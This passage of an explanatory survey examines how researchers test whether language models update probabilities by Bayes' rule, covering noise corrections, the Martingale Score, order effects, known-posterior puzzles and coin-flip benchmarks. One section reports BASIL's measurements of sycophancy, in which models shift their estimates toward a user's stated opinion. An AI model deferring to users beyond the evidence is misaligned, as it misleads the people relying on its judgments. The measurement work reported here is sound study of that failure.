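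Interpretationist philosophers would judge whether a system has beliefs by how well attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. By that standard, Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence that strong models have beliefs, at least for yes/no questions of the kind they used. But Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it only plausible that language models have credences, and the evidence they reviewed was inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the numbers researchers report may generally be wrong, because the methods of measurement may not track those credences.

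### How noise can fail a perfect Bayesian

Suppose a model has beliefs and updates them perfectly, but its reports contain random errors, perhaps from random sampling of words or small differences in wording. An evaluator collects priors and posteriors on many questions and fits a line to see whether the reported prior predicts the change in belief. For a Bayesian with a correct model of the evidence, the slope should be zero. The Martingale Score is a slope of this kind.

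Let the true priors have a variance of 0.04 and let every report add an independent error with a variance of 0.01. Then

reported prior = true prior + first error

reported change = true change + second error − first error

The first error appears in both lines with opposite signs. A prior that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, because the next report doesn't repeat the error. The slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the reported prior:

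slope = (0 − 0.01) ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2

If the priors average 0.5 and the model reports a prior of 0.8, its reported probability will then fall by 0.06 on average, although the model has made no mistake. The evaluator will conclude that the model overreacts to evidence.

Noise can also make an agent pass the test when it should fail. Suppose an agent's beliefs become more extreme in a predictable way, with a true slope of 0.25. The covariance of its true changes with its true priors is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The noise cancels this exactly, so the measured slope is zero.

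Noise also increases measured movement. Each measured change in belief contains the errors in two reports, so noise adds 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the average movement per step. It lowers measured uncertainty by the same amount at the start and the end, so the measured fall in uncertainty doesn't change. Agent A's movement after one signal would rise from 0.09 to 0.11, and its ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.22. Over ten steps, noise would add 0.2 to total movement, which should average only 0.25 for a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and ends up certain.

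### Correcting for the noise

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose batches of experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. A separate model read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. Akke and colleagues also inferred each model's beliefs from the experiments it chose, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.759.

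To correct the slope, they used a third, earlier report:

corrected slope = Cov(change in belief, earlier report) ÷ Cov(current report, earlier report)

The error in the earlier report is not in the current report or the next one, so the errors no longer produce a false covariance. To correct movement, they estimated the noise from successive changes in belief. Two successive changes share the error in the middle report, with opposite signs, so for a Bayesian the average product of the two changes is the negative of the noise variance. With the numbers above, this average is −0.01, and multiplying it by −2 gives the 0.02 to subtract.

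Both corrections were tested on 300 simulated runs of a perfect Bayesian with noise added to its beliefs. Correction changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. Neither corrected value was distinguishable from zero.

All five real models still overreacted to new results after the correction. If anything, the finding on movement understates their overreaction. Beliefs that really swing back and forth also make the product of successive changes negative, so the correction subtracts some genuine overreaction along with the noise.

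Both corrections assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated from one report to the next. The first assumption fails if the judge always reads too much confidence into the reasoning, or if B exaggerates. The second may fail if the model can see its last answer, because it could repeat that answer along with its error. Using fresh conversations makes independent errors more likely. It also lets the evaluator use a simpler remedy, which is to ask each question in ten fresh conversations and average the answers. This reduces the noise variance to 0.001 and the false slope from −0.2 to about −0.024. She should also vary the wording, because ten identical prompts would share any error that the wording causes.

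A failed test can therefore reflect a fault in the measurement, as well as in the updating rule or the model of the evidence. A pass supports a conclusion only about probabilities elicited by the evaluator's method, since the same model might fail if she used token probabilities or fresh conversations. Atwell and colleagues keep their claims within this limit. They define a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities they elicit, which they call "behavioral commitments", and don't assume that these match any internal state. An evaluator who does the same still has to state in her certificate how she elicited the probabilities.

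## Tests that compare a language model's answers with one another

A *self-consistency test* compares a system's answers only with one another. Evaluators use such tests on questions with no known correct posterior, such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end. Filbry and colleagues also run them before comparing a model's answers with a correct posterior, because that comparison means little if the model's own probabilities are inconsistent.

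Some of these tests also ask the agent for likelihoods, which the plain before-and-after check leaves out. An evaluator who has only priors and posteriors for a yes/no question can nearly always find likelihoods that make the agent's updates fit Bayes' rule, but she can't choose them once the agent has stated its own. Suppose agent D, which goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after either signal, reports that 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones produce the signal "false". By Bayes' rule, D should then go to 0.2 after "false", not 0.9. To pass, it would have to report 50% and about 6%, the likelihoods of the Bayesian who expects retractions. Stated likelihoods also distinguish agent B, which puts the signals' accuracy at 95%, from the agent that correctly puts it at 80% but overreacts.

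But B passes even though its 95% is wrong, and so does an agent that answers 0.5 to everything, including both likelihoods. A pass therefore supports a stronger form of claim 1, that the outputs fit Bayes' rule under the system's *own* stated likelihoods. It doesn't support claim 2, which requires likelihoods that are correct or stated by the evaluator. A failure counts against the updating rule only if the system relied on the likelihoods it stated.

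### Correlating updates with likelihoods

Imran and colleagues built their test, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, on the odds form of Bayes' rule. It compares two possible answers, which they call classes:

expected update = log [P(evidence given class 1) ÷ P(evidence given class 2)]

observed update = log [P(class 1 given evidence) ÷ P(class 2 given evidence)] − log [P(class 1) ÷ P(class 2)]

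The coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over many cases. In one case, the classes are two possible favourite authors of the speaker, William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, and the evidence is the statement "I prefer reading social observers." The expected update comes from the probability that the model gives to "social observers" after each author's name. The observed update comes from how much the statement changes the probabilities of the two names. Separate copies of the model supply the prior, the likelihood and the posterior, so no copy can calculate one from the others.

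GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covered ten categories and produced 6,460 cases. The models came from five families and had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. The table gives the results for the largest model listed in each family.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
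| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters. But even the best model moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the updates. The employer's colleague, who squares every likelihood ratio, would get a perfect coefficient of 1, because her updates are always exactly twice what they should be. Her error would show up in the gradient of observed against expected updates, which would be 2 instead of 1. An evaluator therefore needs both the correlation and the gradient to support even claim 1.

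All the gradients that Imran and colleagues measured were well below 1. With a gradient of 0.482, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of about 2, and moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.66 instead of 0.8. Gradients this low could reflect underreaction to the evidence or errors in the likelihoods. Random error in the likelihoods spreads out the expected updates without changing the observed ones, which lowers both the gradient and the correlation. Imran and colleagues found lower gradients where the evidence was less probable, but did not settle on a cause.

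The trend with size may also depend on the choice of measure. Lukas Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier test measured errors, which can penalise a model for making more confident predictions. They tested no models with more than 15 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

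### When the evidence includes someone's opinion

BASIL, the study of deference by Atwell and colleagues, measures errors directly. It asks a model in words for the prior probability of an outcome, the likelihood of some evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, and the posterior. The model's prior and likelihoods determine, by Bayes' rule, the posterior it should have reported. With a prior of 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the posterior should be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18) = 0.57, so a model that reports 0.75 is off by 0.18. The *Bayesian error* is the root mean square of these differences.

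The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. For the first two, another model wrote the evidence, which consisted of scenarios that would make an outcome more likely. When Atwell and colleagues asked directly for percentages, GPT-4o-mini had the smallest error, at 0.197, compared with 0.269 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.454 for Mistral 7B. The errors depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true, the error rose to 0.420 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.498 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

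Some of the error may come from rounding. A specific scenario is improbable whether or not the outcome occurs, so both likelihoods may be close to zero. If a model estimates them at 1.4% and 0.6% but writes 1% for both, the likelihood ratio changes from 2.3 to 1. An evaluator could avoid this by asking for the ratio itself.

Atwell and colleagues also ask for the overall probability of the evidence, but instead use a value they calculate from the prior and the two likelihoods. Comparing the stated and calculated values would test whether the answers obey the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies a test of this kind to frontier models. The test compares a model's direct answer with the average of its answers under different explanations of the evidence, weighted by the probability it assigns to each explanation. Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organisation LawZero,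 motivated the test. It can answer in either way, and its training penalises inconsistencies.

BASIL is mainly meant to measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence justifies. The model gives its posterior three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger who believes the outcome will occur, and with "I believe" in place of the stranger. Adding the user's opinion to the prompt changed the log odds by 0.398 for GPT-4o-mini, enough to move a belief from 0.5 to 0.60, and by 1.161 for Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move it to 0.76. A stranger's opinion accounted for most of GPT-4o-mini's shift, and replacing the stranger with the user added only 0.075.

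The test uses a stranger's opinion to measure how much an opinion is worth as evidence, and counts any extra shift as sycophancy when the opinion is the user's. This assumes that a user's opinion is worth no more than a stranger's. A Bayesian who thought that strangers are right 55% of the time and users 60% would show an extra shift of about 0.20, which is what Atwell and colleagues measured for Phi-4. That belief is plausible, since users often know more about their own situation than they put in the prompt. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to ask the model how likely a user is to hold the opinion if the outcome will occur, and how likely if it won't.

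The Bayesian error has the same problem, because the calculated posterior leaves out the user's opinion. Suppose a model's own figures imply a probability of 0.8 for a hypothesis before the user gives an opinion. If the user then supports the hypothesis, and the model assumes the user is right 60% of the time, it should raise the probability to 0.857, but the test counts this as an error of 0.057.

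Deferring to the user can also reduce the measured error. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 when its own figures imply 0.8 will have a smaller error if a user's encouragement pushes it to 0.78. GPT-4o-mini's error rose by 0.097 in cases where the model had already moved its estimate too far and fell by 0.104 in cases where it hadn't moved it far enough. With the two groups pooled, the change was only −0.012. Atwell and colleagues regard the falls as accidents that hide poor reasoning, and report the two groups separately.

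They also trained Llama 3.2 1B further on its own most consistent answers. The extra shift for a user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift for a stranger, which had been close to zero, rose to 0.657. The trained model defers less overall, but much of the drop in its sycophancy score came from deferring to strangers almost as much as to users.

### When the likelihoods settle the answer

A test that asks a model for likelihoods loses most of its power if those likelihoods are extreme. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 420 conversations for each model in the first study. In the scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently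 performed surgery, and estimates the probability again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

In 99% to 100% of trials, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was exactly 0%. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, and the posterior should be 100% whatever the prior was. Claude's typical prior for the man was about 0.67 and GPT-4o's was 0.73, but this difference should not affect the posterior. A program with one rule, that anyone who performs surgery is a doctor, would get every posterior right without using a prior. Human subjects tended to allow that a few nurses perform surgery, so their priors still mattered.

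The questions in a second study were about pilots and flight attendants, and the evidence was contact with air traffic control. The likelihood ratio was infinite for 99.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 95.6% of Claude's. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models perform the task well and update in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but describe the models' reasoning as rigid and rule-based. The data can't show whether either model weighs a prior against evidence, because almost no case required it.

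The test could still detect a failure to reach 100%, and Claude's results depended on the order of the questions. All 210 of its posteriors were 100% when it gave its likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. In the first order, Claude gave its posteriors after writing that nurses don't perform surgery, so its consistency may come from having that statement in the conversation.

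The infinite ratios also weaken the charge of hypocrisy. After the pilot questions, the models were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this person's statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, both lower than people's. Vitali and Banaji interpret this as condemning someone for reasoning as the models do. But if no nurse performs surgery, both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. A model whose answers implied this, as both models' did in the first study, could consistently give a low rating for accuracy, although that wouldn't explain the low ratings for fairness.

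Weaker evidence would restore the test's power. If the evidence were that the person had worked a night shift, and the model gave this twice the probability for doctors as for nurses, a prior of 0.67 that the person is a doctor should rise to 0.80, and a prior of 0.73 to 0.84. An evaluator could also exclude every case with an infinite ratio and report how many are left.

### Changes that the prior predicts

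Some self-consistency tests don't ask for likelihoods. The Martingale Score relies on the martingale property, that a Bayesian with a correct model can't predict which way its belief will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line to many pairs of beliefs:

change in belief = score × prior + constant

A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move towards the middle. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more than a belief of 0.2.

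The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the tested model's belief at each step. Its estimates correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72.

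With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the disputed opinions. Debate gave less consistent results, with mostly negative scores for forecasting and scores of up to 0.25 for the papers.

He and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling the model in some prompts to stick to its first opinion and in others to question it. The average scores were 0.082 and 0.072 respectively, each with a margin of error of 0.018, so the instructions made no clear difference overall. Telling the model to stick to its first opinion did raise the scores for forecasting. But the only three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning, all on the papers, also came from models given that instruction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures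 stubbornness.

Random error can't explain the positive scores, because independent errors push the slope below zero, but a systematic error could. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 from the start, but its first sentences are tentative and the reader takes them to mean 0.65. As the reasoning becomes more definite, the reader's estimate rises to 0.8. The model's probability hasn't changed, but the model appears to have become entrenched. The model received no outside evidence in these experiments, so all the measured changes arose during its own reasoning.

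Even with perfect measurements, a positive score doesn't show that the updating rule is wrong. Consider a Bayesian who sees signals that are right 80% of the time but believes that they are right only 65% of the time. It starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.65 after "true". A second "true" would take it to 0.775 and a "false" back to 0.5. It expects these two signals in proportions that average to 0.65, but the second signal is actually "true" 68% of the time. Its next belief therefore averages

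0.68 × 0.775 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.687

This is 0.037 above its current belief. After a first signal of "false", its belief falls from 0.35 to an average of 0.313. The slope through these two points is 0.037 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.25. He and colleagues would call this entrenchment, although the agent used Bayes' rule at every step and its only mistake was trusting the signals too little.

An agent that knows the signals are right 80% of the time, but raises the likelihood ratio, 4, to the power 0.447, reports the same beliefs. The table compares both with A and B.

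| Agent | Accuracy it states for the signals | After "true" | Average next belief | Martingale Score | Fits its own likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 95% | 0.95 | 0.838 | −0.25 | Yes |
| Distrustful Bayesian | 65% | 0.65 | 0.687 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Underreacting agent | 80% | 0.65 | 0.687 | 0.25 | No |

The two agents that score 0.25 report the same beliefs and differ only in the accuracy they state, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by asking for likelihoods.

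He et al. cite Molavi's work for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but in that work the claim holds only for agents whose model of the signals is correct.

He and colleagues also found that forecasts were less accurate where the score was further from zero. This suggests that the score detects a real fault, but it can't show whether the fault lies in the updating rule or in the model of the evidence, because a wrong model also makes forecasts less accurate. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, and lower is better. After one signal, it is 0.16 for A and 0.1825 for each of the other three agents in the table. For the papers, He and colleagues found no link between the score and accuracy, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions.

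A score of zero doesn't establish much either. The constant in the regression absorbs any drift that is the same for all priors, so an agent that raised every probability by 0.1 would score zero, even though its average posterior is always above its prior. An evaluator should therefore report the constant next to the score. If both are zero, the result is consistent with claim 1, but nearly any result would be. It gives little support to claim 2, because an agent that never changes its mind would get the same result.

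### Overreaction to experimental results

Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern, overreaction, when models saw real data. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose biochemical experiments and then saw the results. The noise-corrected slope was negative and excess movement was positive at every step, and both indicate overreaction. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

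Akke and colleagues gave every model three versions of the task to test whether knowledge of chemistry caused the overreaction. One used the real names of the chemicals, another used generic labels with chemical properties, and the third was an abstract puzzle with options such as birds and makes of car. The models overreacted in all three versions. Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have rich prior knowledge and no new data, as in the experiments by He and colleagues, and overreact when a few noisy results come in.

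These findings can also be read another way, as B's score of −0.25 shows. A Bayesian who overestimated how informative the experiments were would also have a negative slope and excess movement. The second model, which read the reasoning, may also have contributed to the findings. The beliefs it reported were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether it or the models being tested were at fault. Exaggerated reports look like overreaction, even after a correction for random noise. However, beliefs inferred from the experiments that the tested models chose gave the same result.

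### Changing the order of the evidence

The best-known early test of this kind concerned *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information. In one example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to generate the rest. The patients are in no particular order, so the predicted outcome for patient 51 should, on average, match the one for patient 100.

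One study had a language model continue a series many times. It checked that the average generated value was the same at every position in the series, and that the difference between two later values, multiplied by an earlier value, averaged zero. It compared the results with the range that a reference Bayesian model would produce.

The data were simulated coin flips, numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range for the next 25 flips; GPT-4 was the main exception. When the test ran for 100 further flips instead of 25, models left the range more often. In the main experiment with normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both models tested on the patient texts failed too. Falck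 and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

This test is stricter than the Martingale Score in one respect. The model generates the signals itself, so they arrive exactly as often as it predicts, and wrong beliefs about their frequency can't explain a failure. B would pass this kind of test because, at 0.95, it would generate another "true" about 90% of the time.

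But the conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. Multiplying a language model's predictions for each next symbol gives a probability for every possible series, and each prediction is the conditional probability under that distribution, so in this sense the predictions can't violate Bayes' rule. The test results contradict the assumption that order doesn't matter. A Bayesian who thought that a coin's bias drifts over time would also violate that assumption. The test therefore refutes one version of claim 1, in which the model of the evidence has to be exchangeable.

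Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the idea to ordinary questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers from separate conversations at the start removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. A program that picks its first answer at random and then repeats it for ever satisfies even the full property without learning anything.

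Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that current models aren't exactly exchangeable and ask how much this costs. They measure the extra *log loss*, which is how much more surprised the model is by the next observation, on average, than a Bayesian reference would be. For any set of examples, they prove that

average loss over single orders = loss of the order-averaged prediction + cost of using one order

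The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the order makes no difference to the prediction. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 with the examples in one order and 0.5 with them in another. The average is correct, but each answer is off by 0.1, which raises the expected log loss by an average of 0.031 bits.

With 256 examples in one order, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits on two-valued data and 0.039 bits on four-valued data. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 0.011 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, but the example shows that a loss of a few hundredths of a bit can correspond to an error of ten percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average error on two-valued data was about four percentage points.

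With so many examples, a low loss is also weak evidence of Bayesian updating, because a program that predicts the observed frequency does almost as well. Bayesian predictions differ more from the observed frequency when there are few examples. After four binary examples, both Qwen models' predictions, averaged over the order of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequency. Adding one to each count before calculating the frequency matched the models' predictions nearly as well as the Bayesian reference did, but this method gives the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior.

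These comparisons use an outside reference, so they test more than self-consistency and bear on claim 2 for this kind of data. However, "in expectation" refers to a prediction that the evaluator calculates by averaging over many orderings of the input, while a single prompt gives the answer for only one ordering. Chlon and colleagues recommend this averaging when the order is arbitrary, as with a set of retrieved documents.

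## Tests against a known correct posterior

Agent B overestimates how reliable its signals are, but its updates fit the likelihoods it states, so comparing the two can't reveal the error. An evaluator will detect it if she supplies the likelihoods herself. She tells the agents that half of all claims are true and that each signal is right 80% of the time, so the correct posterior after a "true" signal is 0.8. A gives this answer and passes. B fails with an answer of 0.95, and C and D fail with 0.9.

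In a *known-posterior test*, the evaluator fixes the prior and likelihoods and so knows the correct answer. A pass supports claim 2, that the system's outputs fit Bayes' rule under the correct likelihoods or those the evaluator has stated. But the test works only if the system accepts the model it is told to use and the evaluator's own model is right.

A system that doesn't accept the stated model can fail the test even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. A Bayesian that distrusts the model and an agent that underreacts to the evidence can both answer 0.65, so the evaluator would need a further test, such as rescaling the likelihoods, to tell them apart.

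### How the evidence came to be reported

The evaluator's answer key can be wrong even for a simple puzzle. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the host always opens another door with a goat behind it, a contestant who switches wins whenever her first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three. An evaluator could easily miss this by ruling out door 3 and giving the other two doors a probability of 1/2 each.

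The calculation needs the probability that the host *opens* door 3, which differs from the probability that door 3 hides a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others. Let q be the probability that he then opens door 3. Bayes' rule gives

P(car behind door 1, given that he opened door 3) = q ÷ (q + 1)

The correct posterior therefore depends on the host's habits, even though the contestant sees the same thing each time.

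| How the host chooses | Probability of door 1 after a goat behind door 3 |
|---|---|
| At random when he has a choice | 1/3 |
| Door 3 whenever he can | 1/2 |
| Door 2 whenever he can | 0 |
| At random between doors 2 and 3, without knowing where the car is | 1/2 |
| At random between the two goats, even if one is behind door 1 | 1/2 |

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern work out when it is safe to eliminate the excluded possibilities and ignore how the report came about. The report must be equally likely in every state it leaves possible, a condition statisticians call *coarsening at random*. If the host opens door 3, the prize could be behind door 1 or door 2, and the condition requires q to be 1. If he opens door 2 instead, the condition requires q to be 0. No host who always avoids the contestant's door can meet both requirements.

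This problem is common. Grünwald and Halpern show that if a source has only two possible reports, and makes each of them some of the time, the condition fails unless the chance that both reports are true is 0 or 1. The condition is guaranteed only when no two possible reports can be true together. It also holds if someone picks a measuring instrument without regard to the state and reports whatever it shows. An evaluator can't refute the condition from the reports alone, so she has to know how she or her source selected the evidence.

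A prompt in ordinary language can hide the same problem. Suppose a company runs two independent trials of a drug that has a prior probability of 0.5 of working. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. A language model reads that the company has announced a successful trial. If the company chose in advance which trial to report, the posterior is 0.8. If it announces a success whenever at least one trial succeeds, the probability of an announcement is 0.96 if the drug works and 0.36 if it doesn't, so the posterior is about 0.73. A model that treats the announcement as selective might answer 0.73, which would be marked wrong if the answer key is 0.8.

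Some evidence doesn't simply rule out possible states, and the right way to update on it is disputed. In a puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, a soldier called Judy Benjamin is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters tells her that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular area. One well-known method picks the distribution that meets this requirement and departs least from the old one, as measured by relative entropy. It raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to 0.533, although she has learned nothing about which territory she is in. A fuller model that includes what headquarters might have said leaves it at 0.5. An evaluator who wants an undisputed answer key should avoid this kind of evidence.

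### Biased coins

Coin flips avoid the selection problem as long as the evaluator reports every flip. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

(number of heads so far + 1) ÷ (number of flips so far + 2)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, for example, it is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models with calculations of this kind, using the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. The researchers then stated the coin's bias in the prompt. This had little effect on models trained only to predict text, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Versions trained to follow instructions matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%. Scoring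 these models against the stated bias would have shown mostly that their predictions didn't reflect it.

Actual flips had more effect. Three flips in the prompt brought the predictions much closer to the coin's real bias, although some gap remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from poor priors. They say explicitly that this describes the models' predictions and that they are not claiming the models are Bayesian internally.

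One of their own experiments fits that conclusion poorly. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. They then fitted a modified Bayesian calculation that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a discount factor before adding each new flip. A factor of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian answer for a coin with a fixed bias. The best-fitting factors for the models without and with instruction training were 0.88 and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.49 and 0.31 for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.69 and 0.91 for Mistral 7B. With a factor of 0.47, a single head after a long, evenly balanced series moves the predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.77. For a coin with a fixed bias that has landed heads in 25 of 50 flips, another head should move it only to 0.51.

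However, a factor of 1 is the wrong standard here, because the coin's bias changed halfway through. A Bayesian who thought the bias might change would also give old flips less weight, and how much less would depend on how often she expected changes. The models weren't told whether or how often the bias would change. Still, a factor of 0.31 makes each flip count for less than a third as much as the one after it, which discounts old flips far too heavily for a coin that changes once in 100 flips.

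Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (*BayesBench*, 2026) kept the coin's bias fixed, so their reference is correct for the flips they generated. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' often went too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when they saw the flips one at a time in a conversation instead of all in one prompt, although the correct answer is the same. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the agreement Gupta and colleagues found depends heavily on circumstances.

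In their second task, the evidence had a hidden cause. Each model read the average ratings that four types of viewer give various films, which were identified by labels instead of titles. It then saw 50 ratings from a new viewer, and gave probabilities for the viewer's type and for the viewer's rating of another film. The table shows the *total variation distance* between the model's probabilities and the reference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

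| Model | Distance for viewer's type | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were closest to the reference when inferring the viewer's type, but further from it than the smallest models when predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at inferring hidden facts but don't reliably use those facts in their predictions.

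But the reference used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages. You can't tell from an average of 3.5 stars how often a viewer gives 5, so even a perfect Bayesian given only the averages would be some distance from the reference. A model that put nearly all its probability on the rating closest to the average could score especially badly. The distances therefore don't measure errors in updating alone. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the reference had more information and treat it as an upper bound on performance.

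### Learning to imitate a Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the flight task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later used. It has 624 simulated users with different preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The model is given no numerical likelihoods. The paper compares the model with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating every set of preferences as equally likely and updates exactly after each choice.

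The Bayesian Assistant recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, when guessing would give 33%. The language models improved much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Human participants, tested on 48 of the simulated users, went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. None of these models came from the later generation trained to reason at length before answering.

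Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further, in two ways. One used examples in which the recommended flight was always the one the user wanted. The other used examples of the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The table gives accuracy in the final round, on flights and on two tasks that were not in the training examples.

| Model | Extra training | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
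|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | Correct choices | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct choices | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Models trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant did better in every case than models trained to copy the correct choices. In an early round, the Bayesian Assistant makes the guess that the evidence supports, even though the evidence is not enough to identify the correct choice. The advantage also carried over to the new tasks, hotels and shopping. The shopping results are more informative, because choosing a hotel is much like choosing a flight, with four features to weigh, while the shopping task used real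 products with long descriptions and had no exact Bayesian model. On shopping, the models still did worse than models trained directly on that task, and Qwen scored only three points higher when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than when trained on the correct choices.

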